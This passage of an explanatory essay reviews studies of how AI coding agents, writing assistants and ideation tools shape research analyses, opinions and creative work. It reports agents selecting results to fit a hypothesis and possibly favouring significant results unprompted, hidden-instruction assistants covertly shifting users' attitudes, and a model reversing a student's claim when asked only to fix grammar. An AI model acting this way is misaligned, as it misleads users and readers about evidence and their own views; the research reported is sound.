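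But agents don't always converge. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each run proceeded without human intervention or any memory of the others. They compared the results with those of 20 of the 73 human research teams that had already studied the question with the same data.

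Depending on the measure, the agents' methods were about as varied as the human teams' or more varied. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for the human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the agents and the humans broadly agreed on the answer.

Even so, Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving, estimating each effect with the other held constant. None of the 342 models from the human teams did this as their main approach. Both agents also included Eastern Europe in only 5% to 10% of runs, compared with 25% of human teams. With only 20 runs or teams in each group, that difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who accepts the agent's default also accepts an answer that covers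 fewer countries.

### Decisions inside the code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) seems reassuring about who decides in everyday use. The study, mentioned earlier, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions include which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

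This looks like a sensible division of labour, with people setting the aims and the agent handling the details, but the classifier had to assign each decision to one side even when both shaped it. In the farm trial, every analyst made the final choice of measure, yet most of those choices still depended on the agent's coin. Many of the 70% in ordinary sessions could also be decisions where the user approved Claude's suggestion. Most of the sessions involved software, and only about 13% produced analysis or prose, so they may not represent how researchers divide up a study.

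The boundary between planning and execution can also be unclear. Choosing whether to divide the harvest by hectares or by costs is clearly a planning decision if the analyst and the agent discuss it. But if the analyst asks only for "the effect on productivity" and the agent writes code that divides by hectares, the same choice could seem like a coding detail.

Alizadeh and colleagues encountered choices of this kind when they asked agents to reproduce a published study of immigration and social policy. Neither the article nor its supplement described four decisions about preparing the data, including how to sort education codes into three levels and how to classify people outside the labour force when recording self-employment. The agents made these decisions differently from run to run, so the number of survey respondents in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

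These hidden choices usually didn't overturn the findings. When the agents had the details of the original statistical models, their results matched the published ones on direction and statistical significance more than 91% of the time. When they had only a description of the methods, agreement fell to 69% for Claude Code and 78% for Codex. So most execution choices are probably minor, but some are not, and a user can't tell which without seeing them. Given the original code, the agents reproduced the published results almost perfectly, which suggests that the disagreements came from missing instructions rather than a lack of skill.

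Experts don't necessarily supervise those choices more closely. In Anthropic's usage study, each instruction from a user rated as an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from Claude, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts give more precise instructions, which leave Claude less to interpret, but Claude also does more before they next step in.

### When the user's wishes shape the agent

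A person can also influence the agent. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their experiment with two new versions of the instructions. One told the agent that it was a researcher who believed immigration strongly reduced support for social policy. The other told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. The table shows in how many runs the agent concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis.

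| Instructions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select results that fit | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made no clear difference. The instruction to select results changed nearly all of Claude Code's conclusions but barely changed its estimates. Claude Code often stopped committing to a rule for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, ten of its 20 written conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six effects to be negative and statistically significant. Only two did under the instruction to select results.

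A user who gives that instruction is asking for a biased reading, but researchers under pressure to publish could ask for something like it without wanting to mislead anyone. A colleague who reads only the conclusion wouldn't know that the same numbers had supported the opposite verdict under neutral instructions. Other agents may make selective choices without being asked. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) checked whether agents replaying a well-known minimum-wage study favoured the options that gave the most statistically significant results, and found that this depended on the model and the context.

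### Settling the aim before the analysis

Clear instructions seem to help. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), an agent analysed the same medical data under different labels, including a vaccine, alcohol and an unnamed "exposure X", and its results varied with the label. When the instructions specified which effect the user wanted to measure and which variables came after the exposure, the results for the vaccine moved closer to those for the other labels. The experiment used only one model, GLM-5.2, but the result is consistent with the farm trial, where the agent had the least influence once the analysts had a threshold to apply.

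Agents could also make their choices visible to people. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) presents a tool for checking the evidence and reasons behind each option an agent considers. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) uses agents' ability to repeat an analysis with little effort, running many plausible versions to show the range of possible conclusions. An analyst at the cooperative could ask for all 16 combinations of the four choices. If every version cleared the threshold, the agent's leanings would hardly affect the conclusion.

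If only half did, the analyst would have 16 defensible results and could report whichever she liked. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that such selective reporting becomes easier when analyses take little effort to run. The cooperative would still have to decide whether it cared more about land or money, preferably before anyone knew which answer favoured the programme.

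## Does writing with AI change what people say and think?

Writing an opinion piece also requires judgement, because the writer has to decide what to argue as well as how to word it. An AI assistant can change the wording, turning the resident's "I walk there every Sunday" into "the site has recreational value". It can change the position the text takes, turning her objection to clearing any of the forest into an objection to clearing all of it. It can also change her attitude, meaning what she would say about the forest if a neighbour asked her afterwards.

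If writing with AI changes the position in a writer's text but not her own attitude, it has replaced her aim, whereas a change in her attitude means her aim has shifted. Researchers need to measure both the text and the writer's attitude to tell these apart, and not all of them do.

### Assistants built to take a side

Much of this research follows a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which an AI assistant's suggestions favored one side of the debate over whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote alone. Whenever the other 999 participants paused, they saw text suggested by a version of GPT-3 with hidden instructions.

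The assistant had a large effect on the text. Independent judges rated each sentence, and people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, while those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience probably explains part of this. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, compared with a smaller but still clear 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes.

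People's attitudes shifted less than their writing did. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The text shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations and the survey answers by about 0.2. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because one survey question is a noisier measure than a whole post, and noise shrinks standardised differences. Still, the gap suggests that some people posted a stronger opinion than the one they held afterwards.

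Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought at the start, because asking beforehand might have made them feel committed to their answers. Even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side, so people may misjudge how much their opinions have changed.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Of these, 1,485 wrote about standardised tests in education (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). Some wrote alone, and some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. Others read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help.

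People who used the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. That is about as much as the average would shift if half of them moved one point and the rest didn't move.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task, so they didn't have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant shifted towards the side it favoured, while the control group's did not.

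### Reading the arguments, and being warned about them

The autocomplete tool shifted people's views more than a fixed list of its arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the tool's influence came from people working the biased views into their own writing. This is plausible, but repetition and timing could also explain some of the difference. People read the list once, before they started writing, while the tool kept making suggestions as they wrote, based on what they had just typed.

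Writing the assistant's words also can't fully explain why attitudes shifted. According to Dolan, they shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Those people chose to reject every suggestion, so their comparison with the control group isn't randomised. But they probably disagreed with the assistant more than most, which should make a shift towards its side harder to find.

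Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That figure may overstate how many missed the bias, since a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. In the 2023 experiment, which used the same wording, people were better at spotting a slant they disliked. Among those who already shared the assistant's view, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who didn't.

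In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. The researchers had expected a warning to help, because warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

After the task, a message told people that the tool had been biased, and they kept their new attitudes. This comes close to a test of informed endorsement, but most people denied that the assistant had influenced them, so they had little reason to reconsider. A stricter test would show each person their answer from weeks earlier beside the new one, explain that the tool's built-in bias had probably caused the difference, and ask which answer they stood by.

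### How suggestions become opinions

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the mechanism. People might have adjusted their attitudes to match what they had written, or inferred their attitudes from it. Or the assistant's arguments might have come to mind more easily when they took the survey.

*Reactive Writers* looks more closely at the writing process. Its researchers, who again include Jakesch, interviewed 19 people straight after they had written about social media with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session and pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. They also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, which adds detail to the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

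People usually began with their own ideas, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. Then, when they paused to frame a sentence, a suggestion appeared. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. People mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is an easy test to pass. One person who had planned to write more about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People then reworded what they had accepted or added examples from their own lives. This made the text feel more like theirs but usually kept the assistant's main idea.

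Some people who disagreed with the assistant's suggestions wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still influenced what their posts were about. This may be one way suggestions affect people who accept none of them, although arguing against a claim would more likely push someone away from it.

The session logs broadly fit this account. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Because participants were assigned at random, the assistant caused those differences.

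People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic also had about four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of covering it in words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the suggestions' influence, because the assistant continued whatever people were already writing, so someone who started a sentence about bullying was likely to get a suggestion about bullying.

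People also spent much of the time the suggestions might have saved reading and judging them. On average, they took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

Most people felt in control because they could always delete or edit what they had accepted. One person recognised that they had moved away from a neutral stance and said, "I was fine with it." This is some evidence that they endorsed the change, though the researchers revealed the assistant's assigned stance only after the interview. People could also choose only among the ideas they saw. An assistant that keeps suggesting points about addiction and never about friendship can change a post even if its user considers every suggestion carefully.

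### From biased assistants to ordinary ones

Ordinary assistants probably steer writers less than these deliberately biased ones. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 tended to continue the arguments of writers who firmly opposed its assigned view, so they added a second hidden instruction to bring its suggestions back to that view. Without such an instruction, an autocomplete tool would more often continue in the writer's own direction. It might then strengthen the writer's initial view, which is not the effect these experiments measured.

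The experiments show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it. Whether a particular product has a slant on a particular subject is a separate question. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Science News that flipping an election could take as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. To flip an election, an assistant would have to favor one side, and its effect would have to last until polling day. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects.

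In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation*, Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) asked 180 people to brainstorm about practical problems that touched on economics, automation or workplace hierarchy. Each person worked once alone and once with a GPT-4 assistant that supported one set of values, supported the opposite set, or had no assigned side and acknowledged merit in both. GPT-4 then scored the final ideas from 0 to 10. For automation, 0 meant protecting meaningful human work and 10 meant automating for efficiency.

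| Who people brainstormed with | Average score of their final ideas |
|---|---|
| Assistant favouring the high end | 7.49 |
| Nobody | 5.91 |
| Neutral assistant | 5.51 |
| Assistant favouring the low end | 3.65 |

Ideas written with either partisan assistant took on that assistant's values, but the neutral assistant made no detectable difference on average. There is also little sign that the neutral assistant pulled ideas from both ends towards the middle, which an average could hide. Scores were spread about as widely with it (standard deviation 2.97) as without AI (3.16).

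The result is encouraging for ordinary tools but not conclusive. An assistant instructed to weigh both sides may be more even-handed than one without such instructions. Participants had about five minutes and no stake in the problems, and Guo and colleagues didn't test whether their values had changed. GPT-4's scores did agree fairly well with human raters' scores on a sample of the economics answers.

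People felt less ownership of their ideas when they worked with any of the assistants. On a five-point scale, they rated their ownership at 3.87 when working alone and between 2.59 and 2.98 when working with AI. The neutral assistant lowered ownership about as much as the others, even though it left the values in people's ideas roughly unchanged. How influenced people felt was also unrelated to how far their ideas had shifted. Neither a weak sense of ownership nor the control that people felt in *Reactive Writers* is therefore good evidence of whether AI distorted people's goals.

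### Essays that avoid taking sides

An assistant might also lead people to take no side. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 people access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and had the other 45 write without AI. Among those with access, 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and 27 used it heavily, which meant generating roughly 40% or more of their text with it.

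The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative difference, not the percentage of essays that changed sides. If 40% of the control group's essays had been neutral, for example, the figure for heavy users would be about 68%.

Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants who had it chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might have let the model write more of the essay, and might have written a neutral essay without it. The comparison between heavy users and the control group is therefore not randomised.

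Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. But if the light users were as opinionated as the control group, the neutral share would be only about a third higher among the 55 than among the 45, a difference that would be hard to detect with 100 people.

Even if the model caused the whole rise in neutral essays, a neutral essay may still accurately reflect its writer's view. "It depends" is a sensible answer to the question, and some people may have reached it by thinking harder. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the essays failed to convey people's actual opinions, but they measured stance by having another model read the essays, not by asking the writers for their views.

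The writers' own ratings are better evidence that something was lost. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative than the control group rated theirs, and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result. They also reported about as much struggle, perhaps because people who find writing hard were more likely to rely on the model and would have struggled even more without it. These comparisons have the same weakness as the one about neutrality, but we would expect people who hand over much of the writing to find less of their own voice in it.

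It isn't very surprising that satisfaction stayed about the same when people were paid to write an essay on a topic someone else chose. Many people would be content to hand in something competent.

### When the writer asks only for corrections

A writer might finish a draft alone and ask an assistant only to correct it. Abdulhai and colleagues studied how models revise finished drafts, using essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The team gave the original drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the argument. They then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

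The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions using the same comments, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. They also moved the essays in a common direction, which would make different people's work more alike. Losing pronouns can weaken an argument as well as change its style, because people use "I" to introduce their own experience. For example, someone arguing to preserve a forest may rely mostly on their experience of walking there for thirty years.

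AI could change a writer's claim even when asked to fix the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar revision reversed the student's reasoning by changing the text to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped the word "perhaps".

How often that happens is less clear. The team measured change as the distance between numerical representations of two texts. These representations reflect phrasing as well as meaning, so a large distance doesn't prove that a conclusion changed. The expert's comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that received them with an instruction to revise the grammar had conflicting guidance. Without the comments, the average change under the grammar instruction fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini and from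 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini.

The results for "minimal" edits are weaker evidence that the models ignored instructions, because the actual instruction for those edits was to rewrite the essay at a similar length. All three models were also smaller versions of their makers' products, and stronger ones might follow a grammar instruction more closely. Someone who asks only for corrections probably faces less risk than the study's summary implies, but should still check that the essay's conclusion hasn't changed.

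Professionals may check more carefully because their reputations depend on what they write, so Abdulhai and colleagues studied peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. A detection tool nonetheless classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. The team compared one such review with one human review for each of about 9,000 papers. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this 0.3-point difference as a full point. The AI-generated reviews also commented more on reproducibility and less on clarity. Both sets covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain these results, but reviewers who break the rule may judge papers differently from those who don't, even without AI.

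### Saying what one could not say alone

Changing a person's text can also bring it closer to what they mean, because people often have a view before they have the words for it. One participant in *Reactive Writers* found the suggestions similar to what they were already thinking, then explained from experience why they agreed. Another said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without help. If someone is glad to have remembered a point and believes it, including it improves their post. The brainstormers also found it easier to answer with the neutral assistant than alone, rating ease at 4.31 out of 5 with it and 3.47 without it.

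Access to AI didn't make everyone's writing less their own. In the study of money and happiness, light users resembled the control group in their sense of voice and in the content of their essays. This is what one would expect if the loss of voice and the change in content come from having AI write the draft. But these participants chose to use the model lightly, so the result doesn't prove that light use is harmless for everyone.

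The argument that AI assistance helps is especially strong for people who write in a second language. Suppose the resident's neighbour speaks Portuguese at home and can explain in Portuguese exactly why the stream matters, but can write only three plain sentences about it in English. An assistant that turned her Portuguese notes into a fluent English page would change almost all of her English draft, but the result would be much closer to what she means.

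That page would score as badly distorted on the measures Abdulhai and colleagues applied to the student essays. They argue that an assistant should produce roughly what the person would have written with enough time and effort. This is a good standard for the resident, but no amount of effort that evening would improve her neighbour's English. It would be fairer to compare the page with what the neighbour would say in Portuguese.

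Their essay experiment included only native English speakers living in the United States, so it can't show how much non-native speakers gain. Non-native speakers may also face a greater risk, because a changed meaning is harder to spot in a language you read less well. A native speaker could easily miss that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" has replaced its opposite, and the neighbour would be even more likely to miss it. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite research in which AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western norms, which could remove some of what she wanted to say.

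Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The neighbour's Portuguese notes would do the same for her and give her something to check the English against. Designers could show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, as *Reactive Writers* proposes, and put ideas that might change the argument in a sidebar.

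Writing before using AI should make a change of position easier to see. It may do less to keep the AI from changing the writer's attitude, since the students who classified tissue samples alone before working with a biased AI followed its bad advice just as often as those who used the AI from the start.

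## Does AI make creative work better, and does it make it more alike?

The models that revised students' essays about self-driving cars moved the essays in a common direction. This matters more in creative work, because publishers and design teams want different ideas to choose from, and many writers want a story that nobody else would have written. Homogenisation means that different people's work becomes less varied, even if each piece is as good as before or better. To study it, researchers have to score each piece and also compare all the pieces with each other.

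### Scoring quality and variety

Researchers usually divide creative quality into novelty and usefulness, because a random string of words is novel but not useful. People who don't know which pieces involved AI then rate each piece on both qualities. For stories, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, defined usefulness as suiting the audience and having the potential to become a book that a publisher would take on.

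To measure variety, researchers use a model that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that serve as coordinates. Texts with similar content and style get similar numbers. Researchers then treat each embedding as an arrow from the same starting point and use the cosine of the angle between two arrows to measure how alike the texts are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

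Suppose three people each write a story about the sea. Without help, one writes about a smuggler's daughter, another about a mutiny over a cat, and the third about a lighthouse that moves. Then an assistant gives them all the same idea, a map to a hidden island, and all three use it. Two dimensions are enough to show the effect on the stories' embeddings, though real embeddings have hundreds or more.

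| Writer | Rating alone | Angle alone | Rating with AI | Angle with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0° | 5 | 40° |
| Ben | 5 | 60° | 6 | 60° |
| Cara | 6 | 120° | 7 | 80° |

Each story's score rises by one point, but the angles between the stories shrink, so the average similarity of the three pairs rises from 0.17 to 0.88. The higher scores may still be correct, because raters judge novelty against what they have read before, and a hidden map may be new to them. Only someone who reads all three stories will notice that each contains a map.

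These measures are rough because they pick up phrasing as well as meaning, as in the study of student essays, and different embedding models can give different results. High variety isn't always good, because a piece that ignores the instructions will also differ from the rest.

### The trade-off in short stories

Doshi and Hauser ran the first well-known experiment to demonstrate this trade-off. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups: the first wrote alone, the second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Nobody could paste an idea into their story. Nearly nine in ten of the writers who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people then rated the stories, and each story received about 12 ratings.

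| Change compared with writing alone | One idea offered | Up to five offered |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Five ideas raised novelty by about 0.3 points and usefulness by about 0.45 on a nine-point scale. The rise in similarity was roughly a tenth of the range of the unassisted stories' scores, which spanned only 8.1 points. This is only a rough guide to its size, because a range depends on the two most extreme stories.

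The benefit went mainly to people who had scored low on a short creativity test beforehand. With up to five AI ideas, their stories scored 10.7% higher on novelty and 11.5% higher on usefulness. This brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas. Writers didn't rate their own stories any higher with AI than without it, even though readers saw an improvement.

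Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the assistant, but if all of them use it, readers get a narrower choice of stories.

The set-up may have made the stories more alike than ordinary use would. Everyone who asked for a sea story idea got a reply to the same one-line prompt, which writers could not change. A writer who told the assistant about her grandfather's trawler would presumably have got something more distinctive. But these writers had to write every sentence themselves, and people who can paste in whole paragraphs might produce more similar stories.

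### Do later studies and newer models change the picture?

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies published up to May 2025. People with AI produced more creative work than people without it (Hedges' *g* = 0.27, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.53). The AI-assisted work was also less varied, by 0.86 (0.40 to 1.33). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece would be more like the others in its group than about 80% of unassisted pieces are like the others in theirs.

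The estimated loss of variety is much larger than the estimated gain in quality, but it is based on six comparisons from four studies. Removing one outlying result reduces it to 0.66, which is still a clear loss. The quality estimate is also fragile, because removing any one of certain results makes its interval include zero. For creative writing alone, the average gain in quality was close to zero (0.05).

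Better models didn't clearly lead to larger creative gains. People working with GPT-3.5 gained more than people working with GPT-4, though the studies also differed in their tasks and participants. Holzner and colleagues had too few results on variety to compare models on that measure.

Some newer evidence comes from models writing alone. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten LLMs with human stories from an online forum for writing prompts. The LLMs' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones, and frontier models in particular converged on a generic average narrative. Raising the randomness of the output or telling the model what to avoid didn't fix this.

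Better prompts may help more. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) also found that newer models had no notable advantage when the prompts were basic. But when the prompts included an invented author's biography for each text, average similarity in one genre fell from 0.68 to 0.58. The paper also reports more variety within genres among AI texts than among human ones, which is hard to reconcile with Thennal and Hatzel's result. The two studies used different kinds of fiction and different measures, so both may be right about their own material.

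A few experiments with people found no loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's design with ideas from several AI characters, and similarity didn't rise significantly. However, it had only 97 stories, so it could easily have missed a small rise. *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024) cites a large experiment in which seeing AI ideas made people's ideas more varied as a group but no better individually. Homogenisation is therefore common but not inevitable, and newer models don't seem to be the reason some studies avoid it.

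### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

What the assistant does with a person's idea may matter more. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) randomly assigned 486 people to five ways of finding a new use for car parts such as cameras, sensors and speakers. All the assistants used GPT-4.1.

One assistant rewrote a first idea of at most ten words. Another offered alternative ideas and ways to develop them. A third gave people facts about the car parts and analogies from other fields, then asked questions about the idea they chose. Some people had an ordinary chatbot instead, and some had no AI. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated every idea for originality and usefulness.

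| Group | Quality | Variety | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI made suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Variety here is the average distance between an idea and the rest of its group, so a higher number is better.

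Ideas were best, but least varied, when the AI rewrote them. Ideas also improved when the AI asked questions, and they stayed as varied as those from the ordinary chatbot. The paper's abstract says both questions and suggestions led to better ideas, but suggestions made no significant difference to quality. People who answered the AI's questions felt more ownership of their ideas than people whose ideas the AI rewrote, but less than people who had no AI.

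Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each AI group to see what people had contributed. In the rewriting group, 90% accepted the new version without developing it. People who got suggestions mostly added small details, many of them taken from the suggestions. People who got questions added much more of their own. Asking questions is a form of scaffolding, in which the AI questions, prompts or gives feedback while the person produces the work. Scaffolding took people more effort than having the idea rewritten, and that effort may be why it worked.

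The ordinary chatbot's result is unusual because quality didn't change and variety stayed high. Some of that group's ideas ignored the task's limits, which would raise variety without making the ideas more valuable. People also had to work out for themselves what to ask for.

A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, had mostly the same results. Questions and rewriting raised quality by about the same amount, and suggestions again had no clear effect on quality. This time, however, suggestions kept variety high, and ideas developed through questions were less varied than those from the ordinary chatbot. Rewriting over several rounds, with the person choosing between options, was no worse for variety than asking questions but much worse for ownership. Questions therefore look like the safest design for both quality and ownership, but their advantage for variety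 is less certain. The experiments also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the facts and analogies that came with them.

### Does the sameness come from the model or from people's aims?

People in experiments often want to finish and get paid. Someone who doesn't care whether her story is original has little reason to change a competent draft, so similar stories might reflect the writers' goals. If goals fully explain the similarity, people who want to be original should write stories as varied with AI as without it, whereas goals should make no difference if the model fully explains it.

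Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this in two experiments. In one, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 wrote a pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group could use an AI assistant as they liked (OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for the stories). Separately, half competed for bonuses for the most original entries, and half could earn a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

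AI made the writing more alike whether people were rewarded for quality or for originality. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding measures, and AI-assisted work was significantly more similar in 19 of 28 comparisons. But among people with AI, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches than those rewarded for quality on six of the seven measures. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but the differences weren't significant. Even when rewarded for originality, people with AI produced less varied work than people writing alone.

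The model supplied similar text, and people's aims affected how much of it they kept, so neither explanation is enough by itself. Most participants asked for at least one complete draft, and many of the drafted stories opened with the narrator waking up somewhere. These first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the versions people submitted. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He that also traced the loss of variety to the text the model contributed.

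Rewarding originality changed how people used the assistant, but they kept using it. In the typical pitch written for originality, 67% of three-word sequences came from the AI, compared with 87% in the typical pitch written for quality. Story writers competing to be original spent up to 50% longer composing prompts, with no matching gain in variety. Pitch writers barely changed their prompting but gained much more variety. Jo and Raghavan conclude that most of the recovered variety came from people's own edits.

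Stories by writers who kept little AI text were generally as varied as those written without AI, while stories by writers who kept a lot were much less varied. Writers chose how much to keep, so this doesn't prove that keeping less would make everyone's stories more varied. People who had used AI more tended to keep more of its text, perhaps because they had an aim other than variety, such as saving effort.

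Another AI model scored work written for originality somewhat lower on technical quality. But even among pitches with the same quality score, those written for originality were more varied, so the extra variety didn't come only from careless writing.

The two rewards also came with different instructions. Story writers competing on originality were told to find their voice and stand out among thousands of entries, while the others imagined trying to get an A in a writing class. Pitch writers judged on quality had to communicate the camera's features, which gave them a reason to use the same words. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of changing the rewards and the instructions, and can't show how much the money alone mattered.

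Starting with one's own idea may protect variety only if the writer also does much of the writing. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a study of metaphors, variety fell when AI supplied the ideas but stayed close to normal when AI refined ideas that people already had. In Jo and Raghavan's study, writers planned their stories for up to five minutes before they could use AI, and the stories still became more alike. A metaphor is short, so the person's idea still determines most of it after AI refines it. A story also needs an opening, a narrator and an order of events, and a five-minute plan may leave those choices to the AI.

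In the metaphor study, people writing in a second language, like the resident's Portuguese-speaking neighbour, produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, and they kept this advantage when AI refined their work. This suggests letting them work with AI in their own language, much as she could with her notes about the stream. The advantage is likely to shrink if everyone starts from AI ideas instead.

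### Whose work does it feel like?

People can be pleased with a piece and still feel that somebody else wrote it. Draxler and colleagues called this the "ghostwriter" effect. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) looked for ways to reduce it. They had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach called Emma. The assistant offered one sentence at a time, only when asked, and people could accept or ignore it.

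On a seven-point scale, ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email, which everyone wrote without AI. Giving the assistant a name and a coaching role therefore didn't prevent the loss. But the tasks also differed in kind. People may feel that a cover letter is less their own than an email even when they write both alone, since cover letters follow a formula.

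The effect of personalisation is easier to interpret because Zhang and colleagues varied it between people doing the same tasks. Half the participants received suggestions matched to a sample of their earlier writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the others, even though the share of AI text in their work was about five percentage points higher.

That may be reasonable. A sentence that sounds like the writer may express her meaning better than one she struggled with. But a designer could also increase people's feeling of ownership by imitating their voice, without giving them any more say over the content. Jo and Raghavan likewise found that people who kept a lot of AI text often described the result as their own and said they had stayed in control.

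Evaluators in Doshi and Hauser's study rated the stories and then learned which writers had received AI ideas. They gave those writers at least 25% less credit for ownership, though most still considered the writing a creative act. The writers had composed every sentence, so the evaluators seem to have cared a good deal about where the ideas came from.

### Finding a better aim or losing the first one

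A surprising suggestion can help a writer discover what she wants to write, or lead her away from it. Suppose a woman plans a story about her grandmother's journey to a new country, and an AI assistant drafts a version that includes an unopened letter. She might realise that she is interested in everything her grandmother never talked about, and rebuild the story around that. Or she might keep the letter because it makes a tidy ending, and end up with a mystery about a letter instead of the story she wanted to write about her grandmother.

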